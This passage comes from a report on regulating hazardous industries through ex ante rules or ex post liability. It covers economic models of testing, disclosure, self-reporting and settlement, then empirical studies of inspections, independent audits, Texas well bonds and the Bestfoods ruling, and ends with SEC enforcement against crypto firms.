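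Under negligence, a company's incentive to test depends heavily on how courts treat ignorance. Suppose a court expects a redesign whenever the battery is flawed, even if the company didn't know about the flaw. A company that finds the flaw and redesigns the battery spends $25 million but owes nothing for the remaining $40 million of damage. Before subtracting the price of the test, knowing whether the battery is flawed is worth an average of $15 million to the company but only $7 million to society. The company might therefore pay more for a test than the test is worth to society. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article that, for this reason, negligence gives firms too strong an incentive to learn about risks.

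If the court asks only whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew, a company that never tested owes nothing, because it had no reason to redesign the battery. It would refuse even a free test, because bad news would oblige it to spend $25 million. The court could correct this by treating the failure to test as negligence. Shavell compared negligence rules based partly on the decision to become informed with rules based only on the level of care, and concluded that the result depends on the details of the rule.

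Insurance can also give a company a reason not to test. An insurer that knew the company hadn't tested would charge about $20 million for full cover. If the company tested and found the flaw, it would pay $25 million for the redesign and $40 million for insurance. If it found no flaw, it would pay nothing. Testing would therefore lead to an average cost of $13 million, but a cautious company may prefer to pay a certain $20 million than face a one-in-five chance of paying $65 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that insured firms may turn down free information for this reason under both strict liability and negligence. In their model, uninsured firms choose to learn.

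### Compulsory disclosure

Requiring firms to publish what they find is meant to stop them from hiding bad results, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that it also gives firms less reason to test, because they would have to publish any bad news.

Their basic model has no liability, so buyers bear any harm. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that learns its product is dangerous can stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested.

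For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause an average of $4 of harm per unit. Its maker earns $25 million if buyers know it is harmless, $16 million if they expect $2 of harm per unit, and $9 million if they expect $4. These profits are consistent with a straight-line demand curve.

Under compulsory disclosure, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so it earns $16 million. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $25 million or $9 million, an average of $17 million, so a firm will pay at most $1 million for the test.

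Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test. A third of the firms that stay silent are then hiding a bad result. Buyers expect $2.67 of harm from a silent firm's product, and the firm earns about $13.4 million. A firm that tests has an even chance of raising its profit to $25 million and can stay silent otherwise, so the test is worth about $5.8 million. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive because a firm can hide a bad result and because buyers are more suspicious of firms that disclose nothing.

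The test is worth up to $2 million to society in this example. If it costs $1.5 million, firms wrongly skip it under compulsory disclosure. If it costs $5 million, they run it under voluntary disclosure although it isn't worth the money. Polinsky and Shavell find that either system can be better overall, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

Adding a negligence rule changes little, because firms that take due care owe nothing and buyers still bear the harm. Under strict liability, buyers expect full compensation and have no reason to care about the risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. If buyers could reduce the harm themselves, such as by taking a drug with meals, a strictly liable firm would want to publish even bad news. But these results assume that victims always recover their losses, and the battery company's victims do not.

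A government could require firms to run tests as well as publish the results, but it would need to know which tests matter. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. The problem is likely to be worse for new technologies such as AI, because regulators may not know what to test for.

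### Self-reporting

Sometimes a firm already knows that it has broken a rule or caused harm, and must decide whether to tell the authorities. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyse this choice. A firm that reports pays a penalty *r*. If it stays silent, the authority investigates it with probability *p* and, on finding the violation, imposes a larger penalty *s*. The firm reports if

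*r ≤ ps*

If the full fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, a firm will report its violation as long as the penalty for reporting is no more than $100,000. A penalty of exactly $100,000 leaves deterrence unchanged, since a violation costs the firm $100,000 on average whether or not it reports.

Self-reporting lowers enforcement costs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories have spilled chemicals, and the authority inspects a tenth of all factories, or 100. If the 200 report their own spills, the authority needs to inspect only a tenth of the other 800, or 80. Firms that report also face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

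If the chance of detection is only 1 percent, firms will report a spill only if the reporting penalty is $10,000 or less, and at that level a spill costs them almost nothing. If the authority keeps the reporting penalty at $100,000, no firm reports. Raising the full fine to $10 million would help only with firms that have $10 million, so the judgment-proof problem limits self-reporting too.

A firm might also confess to a small spill to hide a large one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of violation, the authority should most often inspect firms that report nothing, and less often as the reported harm rises. It never needs to inspect firms that confess to the worst violations, because they have no worse violation to hide.

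Kaplow and Shavell consider a single authority, but in the United States a confession may also help private plaintiffs. If reporting a spill would add $2 million to the damages a factory expects to pay, and silence costs it $100,000 on average, the factory wouldn't confess even if the authority charged no penalty for reported spills. The authority could threaten a much larger penalty for silence, as federal law does by punishing failure to report releases of hazardous substances with fines and imprisonment. But a firm can report only what it knows, so this threat might also discourage it from monitoring for spills.

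### Defining a duty in advance or case by case

A rule usually costs more to write and a standard costs more to use, so Kaplow's comparison depends largely on the number of firms and disputes.

Suppose a rule costs $3 million to write, each firm spends $5,000 to learn what it requires, and the rule is clear enough to prevent disputes. Under a standard, each firm spends $40,000 on legal advice and each dispute costs $500,000 to decide. For 20 firms and one dispute under the standard, the standard costs $1.3 million and the rule costs $3.1 million. For 200 firms and five disputes under the standard, the standard costs $10.5 million and the rule costs $4 million.

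The agency pays the $3 million to write the rule, while firms pay $8 million of the $10.5 million under the standard. An agency with a tight budget may therefore prefer to proceed case by case even where a rule would be cheaper overall. Some firms will also guess what the standard requires to save the $40,000, and some of them will guess wrong.

A court ruling on a standard can save the next firm money, because the firm can read the decision instead of paying for a new analysis. A settlement is less useful because no court has decided whether the agency was right.

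Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that doesn't know firms' compliance costs. Under a standard, the regulator can infer those costs from what firms do before it sets the requirement. Firms that guess the requirement wrong then have to pay to adjust. A firm that is large relative to its market will also choose its early precautions to influence the eventual requirement, perhaps by doing less than it could afford. Osorio accused the saw makers of something similar over SawStop. Kotowski and colleagues find that firms can't influence a rule this way, although in practice they can still exaggerate their costs while an agency is drafting one.

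### When firms settle and when they fight

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, produced the best-known model of which disputes reach trial. It uses an older condition, which Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain. The parties go to trial if

*P − D > (C − S)/J*

Here *P* is the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning, and *D* is the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chance. *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of arranging a settlement, and *J* is the amount at stake.

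Suppose an agency seeks $10 million, a trial would cost each side $1 million, and a settlement would cost each side $100,000 to arrange. The two sides will then go to trial only if the agency's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 18 percentage points above the firm's. If the agency puts its chance at 70 percent and the firm puts it at 60 percent, any payment between $6.1 million and $6.9 million is better for both than a trial. If the firm puts it at only 40 percent, it will pay no more than $4.9 million, which is below the agency's minimum of $6.1 million, so they go to court.

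Plaintiffs and defendants are most likely to disagree widely about the plaintiff's chances in close cases. In one of Klerman and Lee's illustrations, the plaintiff thinks the defendant's conduct was exactly on the legal borderline, while the defendant thinks it was slightly better than that. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chances at 50 percent, and the defendant puts them at 16 percent. If both thought the conduct was well within the law, the same disagreement about the facts would change their estimates by only about two percentage points relative to each other. A vague standard should therefore produce more trials than a clear rule, other things being equal.

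Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half the cases that go to trial. Klerman and Lee found only modest evidence for this but strong evidence for the more basic claim that tried cases aren't a random sample. Studdert and Mello found that 10 percent of medical malpractice claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one. Defendants were apparently more likely to settle cases they deserved to lose. An agency's win rate in court is therefore a poor guide to the merits of the cases it settles.

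A ruling may also affect the agency's dealings with other firms. Take the agency with a 70 percent chance of winning $10 million, against a firm that puts that chance at 60 percent. If a victory would set a precedent worth another $20 million to the agency, it won't settle for less than $20.1 million, and the firm will go to court. If instead a defeat would cost the agency $20 million in lost authority over other firms, it will accept as little as $100,000 to avoid a ruling. An agency that doubts its legal theory thus has a reason to offer generous settlements.

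A firm that expects a defeat to bring further lawsuits will pay more to settle, provided that the settlement doesn't invite the same lawsuits. But if the agency's terms would end the firm's main business, settling is as bad as losing, so the firm might as well fight. The evidence on unequal stakes is mixed. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) tested a version of Priest and Klein's model that allows for unequal stakes and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

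### Challenging a rule or an enforcement theory

US law lets firms challenge most published rules before an agency enforces them. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let 37 drug makers and their trade association challenge an FDA labelling rule in this way. Some statutes set a short deadline for these challenges, such as 60 days under the Clean Air Act. If the challengers win, the court can usually set the rule aside for the whole industry.

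An enforcement theory, meaning an agency's view of what a general law requires in a particular kind of case, is harder to challenge in advance than a rule. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that, while the FTC's own proceeding was under way, the company couldn't get a court to review the agency's decision to issue a complaint. Firms the agency hasn't accused usually have even less opportunity to challenge the theory. So in most cases, a court examines it only if a defendant refuses to settle.

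Suppose a legally doubtful duty would cost each of 100 firms $1 million, and a lawsuit costing $3 million has a 30 percent chance of overturning it. If the duty is in a published rule, a trade association can spend $3 million for an expected saving of $30 million. If the agency instead pursues the firms one at a time, the first defendant would spend $3 million for an expected saving of only $300,000, so it settles, and each later firm does the same for the same reason. Only a firm with more than $10 million of its own at stake would fight. Competitors could contribute to the first defendant's costs, but each would rather let the others pay, and the defendant could still settle.

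An agency can apply a weak legal theory for years if it chooses its defendants carefully. A published rule is more exposed to legal challenge, and a lawsuit may delay the safety spending that the rule requires across the industry. But if the courts uphold the rule, firms have more reason to invest in equipment that takes years to pay for itself, because they know the duty is likely to last.

### Predictions for the agency records

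If these models are right, the records of the SEC, FTC and FDA should show several patterns:

- Most defendants settle, and those that fight are mainly firms whose central business is at risk. If firms with little at stake fight just as often, the explanation based on stakes is probably wrong.
- Duties that an agency develops through settlements remain unclear for longer than duties that courts have ruled on, and firms outside the settlements keep paying lawyers to interpret them.
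- Trade groups challenge costly rules soon after publication, while enforcement theories reach a judge late or never.
- Where a case turns on what a firm knew, firms write less down or have lawyers control their investigations.
- Firms report and correct more problems when an inspector would probably have found them anyway. This should favour the FDA, with its factory inspections, over the FTC.

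## Experiments and natural experiments in hazardous industries

Very few studies directly compare ex ante rules with ex post enforcement. Most examine one approach that became stronger or weaker for some firms, and compare those firms with others. These studies can show whether inspections or liability change what firms do, and roughly by how much. They can also test parts of the theory, particularly the claim that firms with few assets take too little care.

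The most reliable studies are randomised experiments, in which researchers pick at random which firms face a change in rules or enforcement. When they can't do this, they look for a natural experiment, such as a court ruling that changed the law in only some parts of a country.

### Liability in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can observe every decision to invest in safety, which they can rarely do in a real firm. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, recruited 192 undergraduates in Jena, Germany. The students first added numbers for five minutes, and all but the 12 weakest entered the main experiment with 40 tokens each.

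In each of five rounds, a student faced a 5 percent chance of causing an accident and could pay one token to reduce it to 1 percent. An accident wiped out the money of another student in the room, who held either 30 or 50 tokens and could do nothing to prevent it. The students then played five more rounds with new partners. Everyone made decisions as the possible injurer and learned only afterwards whether they had been the injurer or the victim.

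Some students played without liability, so an accident cost them nothing. Others were strictly liable and had to compensate the victim as far as their tokens allowed. Under a negligence rule, students had to pay only if they hadn't bought the precaution in that round.

The precaution cost one token and prevented at least 1.2 tokens of expected harm, so it was always worth buying from society's point of view. A student who cared only about money would always buy it under either liability rule and never without liability.

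| Rule | Predicted rate of buying the precaution | Actual rate | Students who almost never bought it | Students who almost always bought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 8% | 37% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 10% | 43% |

Liability raised the rate at which students bought the precaution by 16 to 20 percentage points, far less than the 100 points expected if they responded only to financial incentives. Much of the gap comes from students who protected the victim when they had no financial reason to. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish bought the precaution less often. Liability seems to have worked mainly by getting these students to buy it about as often as the others.

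The difference between strict liability and negligence was too small to distinguish from chance. But with 60 students under each rule, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Angelova and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter that did find a difference, although nobody in it played the victim. Over 35 rounds, subjects complied steadily with a reasonable negligence standard, but under strict liability they spent too much on care at first and too little by the end.

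Ability to pay also made little difference. When the victim held 50 tokens, no injurer could pay in full, but strictly liable students still bought the precaution 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when they could pay. The theory behind the judgment-proof problem predicts that they would buy it in both cases, because it was worth buying for any strictly liable student with more than 25 tokens, and injurers always had at least 35. The result is therefore not evidence against the theory, and a test of it would need injurers with fewer than 25 tokens.

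Experiments with students can show whether people understand and respond to the incentives a rule creates, but the incentives here were tiny. Six tokens were worth one euro. When the victim held 30 tokens, buying the precaution under strict liability left a student about three cents better off per round on average, and only if the student turned out to be the injurer and the experimenters chose those five rounds for payment. It isn't surprising that students chose not to buy it a third of the time. A company deciding whether to spend $4 million on fire safety would presumably weigh the costs and benefits more carefully.

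The students also knew the exact odds of an accident, and the injurer always paid whatever the rule required. Real firms have to estimate the odds and may never face a lawsuit. Their managers spend shareholders' money to protect people they will probably never meet, so the 50 percent rate without liability may be a poor guide to what companies would do. The comparison between rules is more useful than the rates, but it covers only two kinds of liability, and no group had to follow a safety rule backed by inspections.

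### Random inspections in California and Gujarat

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is usually misleading. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so inspections can look useless or even harmful because those workplaces had more injuries to begin with. California's safety agency chooses some workplaces to inspect at random, which largely avoids this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

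Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries than the others and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

Inspected firms might simply have reported fewer of their injuries. But if they had hidden mainly minor ones, the average cost of the injuries they reported should have risen. The two percentages imply that it fell by about 19 percent. This is only suggestive, since a few serious accidents can account for much of the cost.

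The study doesn't show how much the firms spent to prevent injuries. A new machine guard or a day of training could prevent some without visibly affecting a company's sales or credit rating. The results therefore suggest that the precautions were cheap relative to the size of the business, but not necessarily free.

More inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to roughly double inspections at randomly chosen factories. An earlier report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary figures for 961 plants. The 481 plants in the programme averaged 3.1 inspections a year, and the other 480 averaged 1.4.

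The extra visits led the regulator to cite these plants for violations more than twice as often and to threaten them with closure nearly twice as often. But it didn't impose significantly more of its expensive penalties, such as closing a plant, disconnecting its water and electricity, or ordering it to install equipment.

Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a reduction more than twice as large. Duflo and colleagues (2018) conclude that the plants complied only slightly more often.

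They attribute the weak result mainly to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of all plants less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The additional random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had rather poor information about which plants were polluting.

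In the depot example, inspectors visit a fifth of sites at random and fine every violator. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, chose most of the sites it inspected and often gave violators only a warning. A plant that expects only another warning has little reason to clean up, no matter how often inspectors come.

This might also explain why inspections worked better in California, although the studies don't test it. Another possible explanation is that the Gujarat experiment added inspections at plants that already received more than one a year, and an extra visit may matter less than the first. The difference in outcomes may also matter, since a workshop can prevent some injuries by rearranging equipment, while cleaning wastewater takes chemicals and power every day.

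### Auditors who don't work for the polluter

Gujarat also requires many polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, which gives the auditor a reason to report what the plant wants.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the audits were largely unreliable. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the required samples. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit.

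The invented readings tended to be just under the limit. For particulate matter (smoke and dust pollution), 73 percent of ordinary audit readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 percent of the engineers' readings at the same plants.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants, to a new audit system. The system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the auditors' visits, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

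False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The change in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. Limiting the most extreme readings, which came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, reduces the overall estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine because the plants had polluted heavily before.

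The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The worst polluters made the largest reductions but mostly stayed above the limit. This is roughly what one would expect if plants were responding to the threat of punishment, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

It is harder to tell whether the plants invested more. Duflo and colleagues asked about spending on pollution control and found no significant difference, but the answers varied so much that the study could have missed a substantial one. Many plants apparently already owned treatment equipment, installed under pressure from the regulator and then left idle. If so, they could have reduced pollution by running it, which costs money but requires no new investment.

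The new system was fairly cheap to run. Proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the rechecks another $180. The researchers used pollution charges from China and Colombia to value the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant. They call this figure tentative, and because they couldn't measure the plants' own costs precisely, they couldn't rule out that society gained nothing overall.

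The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most, because every treated plant received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But random assignment of auditors and independent payment probably depend on each other, because a plant that can still choose its auditor can look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays.

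A reporting requirement is an ex ante rule, and the models of disclosure mostly assumed that what firms publish is true. In Gujarat, requiring reports achieved little until somebody checked them and the people writing them stopped depending on the firms they covered.

### Publicity about violations

Inspections can also influence firms that inspectors never visit, if those firms hear what happened at other firms. In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, generally only when the penalty exceeded a set amount. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below that amount had similar violations, but only those above it received the publicity.

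Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the California study, used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). He found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release.

Publicity looks very cheap compared with inspections, but it can't replace them, because OSHA needs inspections to find the violations it publicises. The comparison also concerns the effect on other workplaces. Press releases could lose some of their force if agencies issued one for every minor violation.

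Johnson's result suggests that the California study may understate the full effect of the inspection programme. The study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, which may also have become more careful after hearing about inspections elsewhere.

### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Texas provides the clearest evidence on firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. An oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater if nobody plugs it at the end of its life. The operator is responsible, but a bankrupt operator can leave the well to the state.

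Many Texas operators were tiny. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) and its appendix report that a fifth of the producers active around the turn of the century had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. Plugging one well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, which could exceed a small operator's annual revenue.

A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to hold a bond or similar financial guarantee for these costs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to the operator's finances and safety record. A firm with few assets therefore had to pay for its risks in advance.

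The requirement took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't postpone their deadlines. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had to hold a bond with that of similar firms that had not yet renewed.

The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year it took effect. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left in both years. Output at the smaller firms fell by about 5 percent, and larger firms took over many of their wells.

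Environmental results improved considerably:

- Departing firms left 65 percent fewer abandoned wells per lease, and the reduction among the smallest 80 percent of firms was 76 percent. The total fell from about 16 abandoned wells a month to about 3.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent, and by 33 percent among the smaller firms.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent for each active drilling rig. The reduction was 51 percent relative to the trend in neighbouring Louisiana.

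The blowout figures are the weakest of the three, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms and had to use statewide totals. Something else might have changed in Texas at about the same time, so he checked the state's other new oil and gas rules from 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes, such as electronic filing of permits. He also checked licence renewals in other years and found no comparable drop in small firms' output.

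Firms with the worst records often left, so part of the improvement came from production moving to safer companies. That shift is good for groundwater, but it doesn't mean a given firm spent more on safety, and the firms that stayed may not have become much more careful. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from firms leaving and how much from greater care by those that stayed.

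Bond requirements combine the two approaches, since they are ex ante rules that make existing liability harder to escape. They leave precautions, such as how to drill and when to plug a well, to the operator and its insurer. Texas operators already had a duty to clean up, and the large response from small firms suggests that the duty alone had given them too little reason to take care.

Bonds have not ended the problem across the industry. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that owners of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas often sell the least valuable ones to firms with lower revenue. About 8 percent of wells changed operators in a typical year between 1992 and 2023, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. Five years after a sale, wells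 that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that hadn't been sold.

The gap was largest for small buyers. An idle well that one small firm sold to another was about 13 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that stayed with a large firm. The pattern resembles shipping companies' plans to put each vessel in a separate firm after the Oil Pollution Act.

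Some owners may also have sold old wells to small firms because a small firm with low costs could run them profitably for longer. Wells that passed to small firms were more likely to keep producing, which is consistent with this. Since the sales weren't assigned at random, it isn't clear how many sellers wanted to avoid the cleanup and how many just sold to an operator with lower costs.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

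A large company can also limit its liability by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary. US law on contaminated sites imposes strict liability for cleanup, but until 1998 federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a parent company must pay for its subsidiary's pollution. That year, the Supreme Court adopted a test in *United States v. Bestfoods* that protected parents better than some of those courts had.

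The ruling changed the law in some regions more than others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries in regions where parent companies gained protection with those in other regions. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parent companies became harder to sue.

Akey and Appel provide unusually direct evidence about safety investment. They found that the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, but found no evidence that production changed or that work moved between plants, so higher production doesn't appear to explain the increase in pollution. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Sussman (2019) puts the reduction in production-related abatement at 15 to 17 percent.

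Subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts accounted for most of the increase in emissions. That fits the judgment-proof model well. Protecting the parent from liability matters mainly when the subsidiary can't pay for the cleanup itself, because the parent is then the main source of money.

Plants report their own emissions to a federal inventory, so the data contain some error. That error could explain the result only if plants started reporting a larger share of their pollution just as their parent companies became safer from lawsuits, which seems unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the ruling only changed how easily a parent company could be held liable, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a country introduced liability where none existed, or abolished it.

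The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that, in a simpler comparison, each additional layer in a corporate structure was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. Some of that association may exist because companies put their dirtiest plants behind the most layers, so it doesn't show that adding a layer increases pollution. The 5 to 9 percent estimate is a better guide to the effect of legal protection because the plants' owners didn't choose the Supreme Court's ruling.

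### When suppliers leave the market

Liability can also lead firms to abandon a product instead of making it safer. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examine such a case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, patients with failed jaw and breast implants began to sue the suppliers of the raw materials as well as the implant makers. Several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, because these sales were a trivial part of a large chemical company's business and the potential legal costs were enormous.

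Galasso and Luo used patents to measure innovation and compared implants with other medical devices. Patenting of implants fell substantially, but polymer patenting by the suppliers of implant materials didn't change significantly. In 1998, Congress passed a law that shielded most of these suppliers from lawsuits over implants.

The suppliers had little control over how implant makers used their plastic, so refusing to sell it was one of the few precautions they could take. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model predicts a similar withdrawal when a firm earns little from an activity that is valuable to others. But fewer patents don't necessarily mean less safety. Some of the implants that were never developed might have helped patients, and others might have failed as the earlier ones did. The study measures how much liability reduced patenting, but not the injuries it may have prevented.

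### Comparing the effects

| Study | What changed | Approach it strengthened or weakened | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Students became liable for accidents | Stronger ex post liability | Precautions up 16 to 20 percentage points |
| Levine and colleagues | Workplaces received a random inspection | Stronger enforcement of ex ante rules | Injuries down 9% |
| Duflo and colleagues, inspections | Visits rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year | Stronger enforcement of ex ante rules | Pollution down about 0.1 standard deviations, possibly by chance |
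| Duflo and colleagues, audits | Auditors became independent of plants | More accurate ex ante reports | Pollution down 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 to 0.14 with extreme readings limited |
| Boomhower | Operators had to hold bonds | An ex ante rule that strengthened ex post liability | Abandoned wells down 65%, water violations down 25% |
| Akey and Appel | Parent companies became harder to sue | Weaker ex post liability | Toxic emissions up 5% to 9% |

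The sizes of these reductions do not show which approach works better, because a 65 percent reduction in abandoned wells and a 9 percent reduction in injuries concern different harms. The policies also differed in strength. A bond that puts a tenth of the industry's smallest firms out of business is a much larger change than one more inspection under a system of rules.

The two Gujarat experiments are easier to compare because they measured the same pollutants under the same regulator. Independent audits appear to have reduced pollution twice as much as additional inspections did. But when the most extreme readings are capped, the estimated effect of audits is only slightly larger than that of inspections, which is imprecise. The evidence that better audits reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce it more than inspections do.

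The change in Texas and the *Bestfoods* ruling moved liability in opposite directions. Small oil producers in Texas caused less harm once they could no longer avoid liability, while financially weak subsidiaries polluted more after *Bestfoods* made it easier for their parent companies to avoid it. In both cases, firms that could pay for their own damage changed much less. This shared pattern matters more than the difference in size between the estimates, and it makes limited assets the best-supported theoretical reason why liability fails.

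There is better evidence that both approaches reduce harm than that either makes firms invest more in safety. The laboratory experiment measured investment perfectly, but its subjects were students spending a few cents. The study of parent companies found that weaker liability reduced investment. The Gujarat audits had no measurable effect on investment, and the California and Texas results could have come from cheap changes in practice or, in Texas, from bad firms leaving the market.

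A direct test would put some firms under a safety rule and similar firms under liability alone. No government is likely to assign firms at random, because it would have to deny some victims the right to sue. Angelova and colleagues suggest adapting their laboratory game. One group of players would be required to buy the precaution and fined if caught without it, while another group would pay for accidents. This would be cheap to run, but a convincing version would need larger stakes and some players with too few tokens to care about being sued.

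## SEC actions against crypto firms

From 2017 to early 2025, the SEC pursued crypto firms under securities statutes from the 1930s. It then dropped many of the cases and began writing rules. Its record shows how firms behave when an agency enforces a duty whose scope is disputed. For crypto firms, investing in safety mostly means protecting customers, for example by keeping their assets separate from the firm's own, guarding the digital keys that control those assets, and telling investors about risks.

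### The Howey test and the duty to register

In the 1940s, the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida orange grove and offered buyers a contract for a sister company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. Many buyers were hotel guests who knew nothing about growing oranges. The Supreme Court held in 1946 that Howey was selling investment contracts, which the statutes treat as securities, even though buyers received deeds to land. The buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts, and this is still the test for an investment contract.

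Suppose a start-up sells digital tokens to pay for a payment network it hasn't built yet. Buyers pool their money and hope that the start-up's work will raise the token's price, so the sale looks a lot like the one in Howey. Later, one buyer resells the token to a stranger on a trading platform. The start-up receives none of the money and has promised the stranger nothing. The main legal question for platforms such as Coinbase was whether the Howey test covers this second sale, and judges disagreed.

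If a token sale is a sale of securities, the issuer must register it with the SEC and publish information about its business, finances and risks, unless an exemption applies. A platform that trades securities must register too. Registration also brings safety duties for brokers, who must keep customers' cash and securities separate from their own.

Crypto firms argued that most tokens give holders no share in a company and no claim on its profits. They also argued that the existing rules didn't fit. Coinbase, for example, matched buyers with sellers, held their assets and settled their trades, jobs that securities law usually expects different firms to do. Some tokens have no issuer to fill in the required forms. Firms accused in court often said that the SEC had never given them fair notice that the statutes applied.

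### Enforcement from 2017 to 2025

In a July 2017 report, the SEC concluded that tokens sold by The DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities, but it brought no charges. The DAO had sold the tokens in 2016 for about $150 million worth of cryptocurrency, and a hacker had then diverted about a third of it. In December 2017, the SEC stopped a token sale by Munchee, the maker of a restaurant review app. Munchee refunded its buyers and paid no penalty.

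After that, the SEC applied the Howey test to crypto mostly through enforcement actions. Stark (2024), in his *Prepared Statement* to a congressional hearing, counted close to 200 crypto-related actions, for fraud as well as failure to register. Most defendants settled.

BlockFi offered accounts that paid customers interest on crypto deposits, which it lent out. In February 2022 it agreed to pay $100 million, half to the SEC and half to state regulators, for selling these accounts without registering them. The SEC also found that BlockFi had misled customers about how much collateral backed its loans. BlockFi stopped opening the accounts for Americans and planned to register a replacement, but it went bankrupt that November before launching it.

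The firms that fought the SEC were mainly those whose central business was at stake, as the models of settlement predict. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020 over its sales of the token XRP. In July 2023, a judge ruled that Ripple had broken the law by selling XRP directly to institutions, but not by selling it on trading platforms, where buyers couldn't know whether their money was going to Ripple. Within weeks, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a case against a different company. Ripple's judge later imposed a $125 million penalty, and both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, so no appeals court settled the disagreement in that case.

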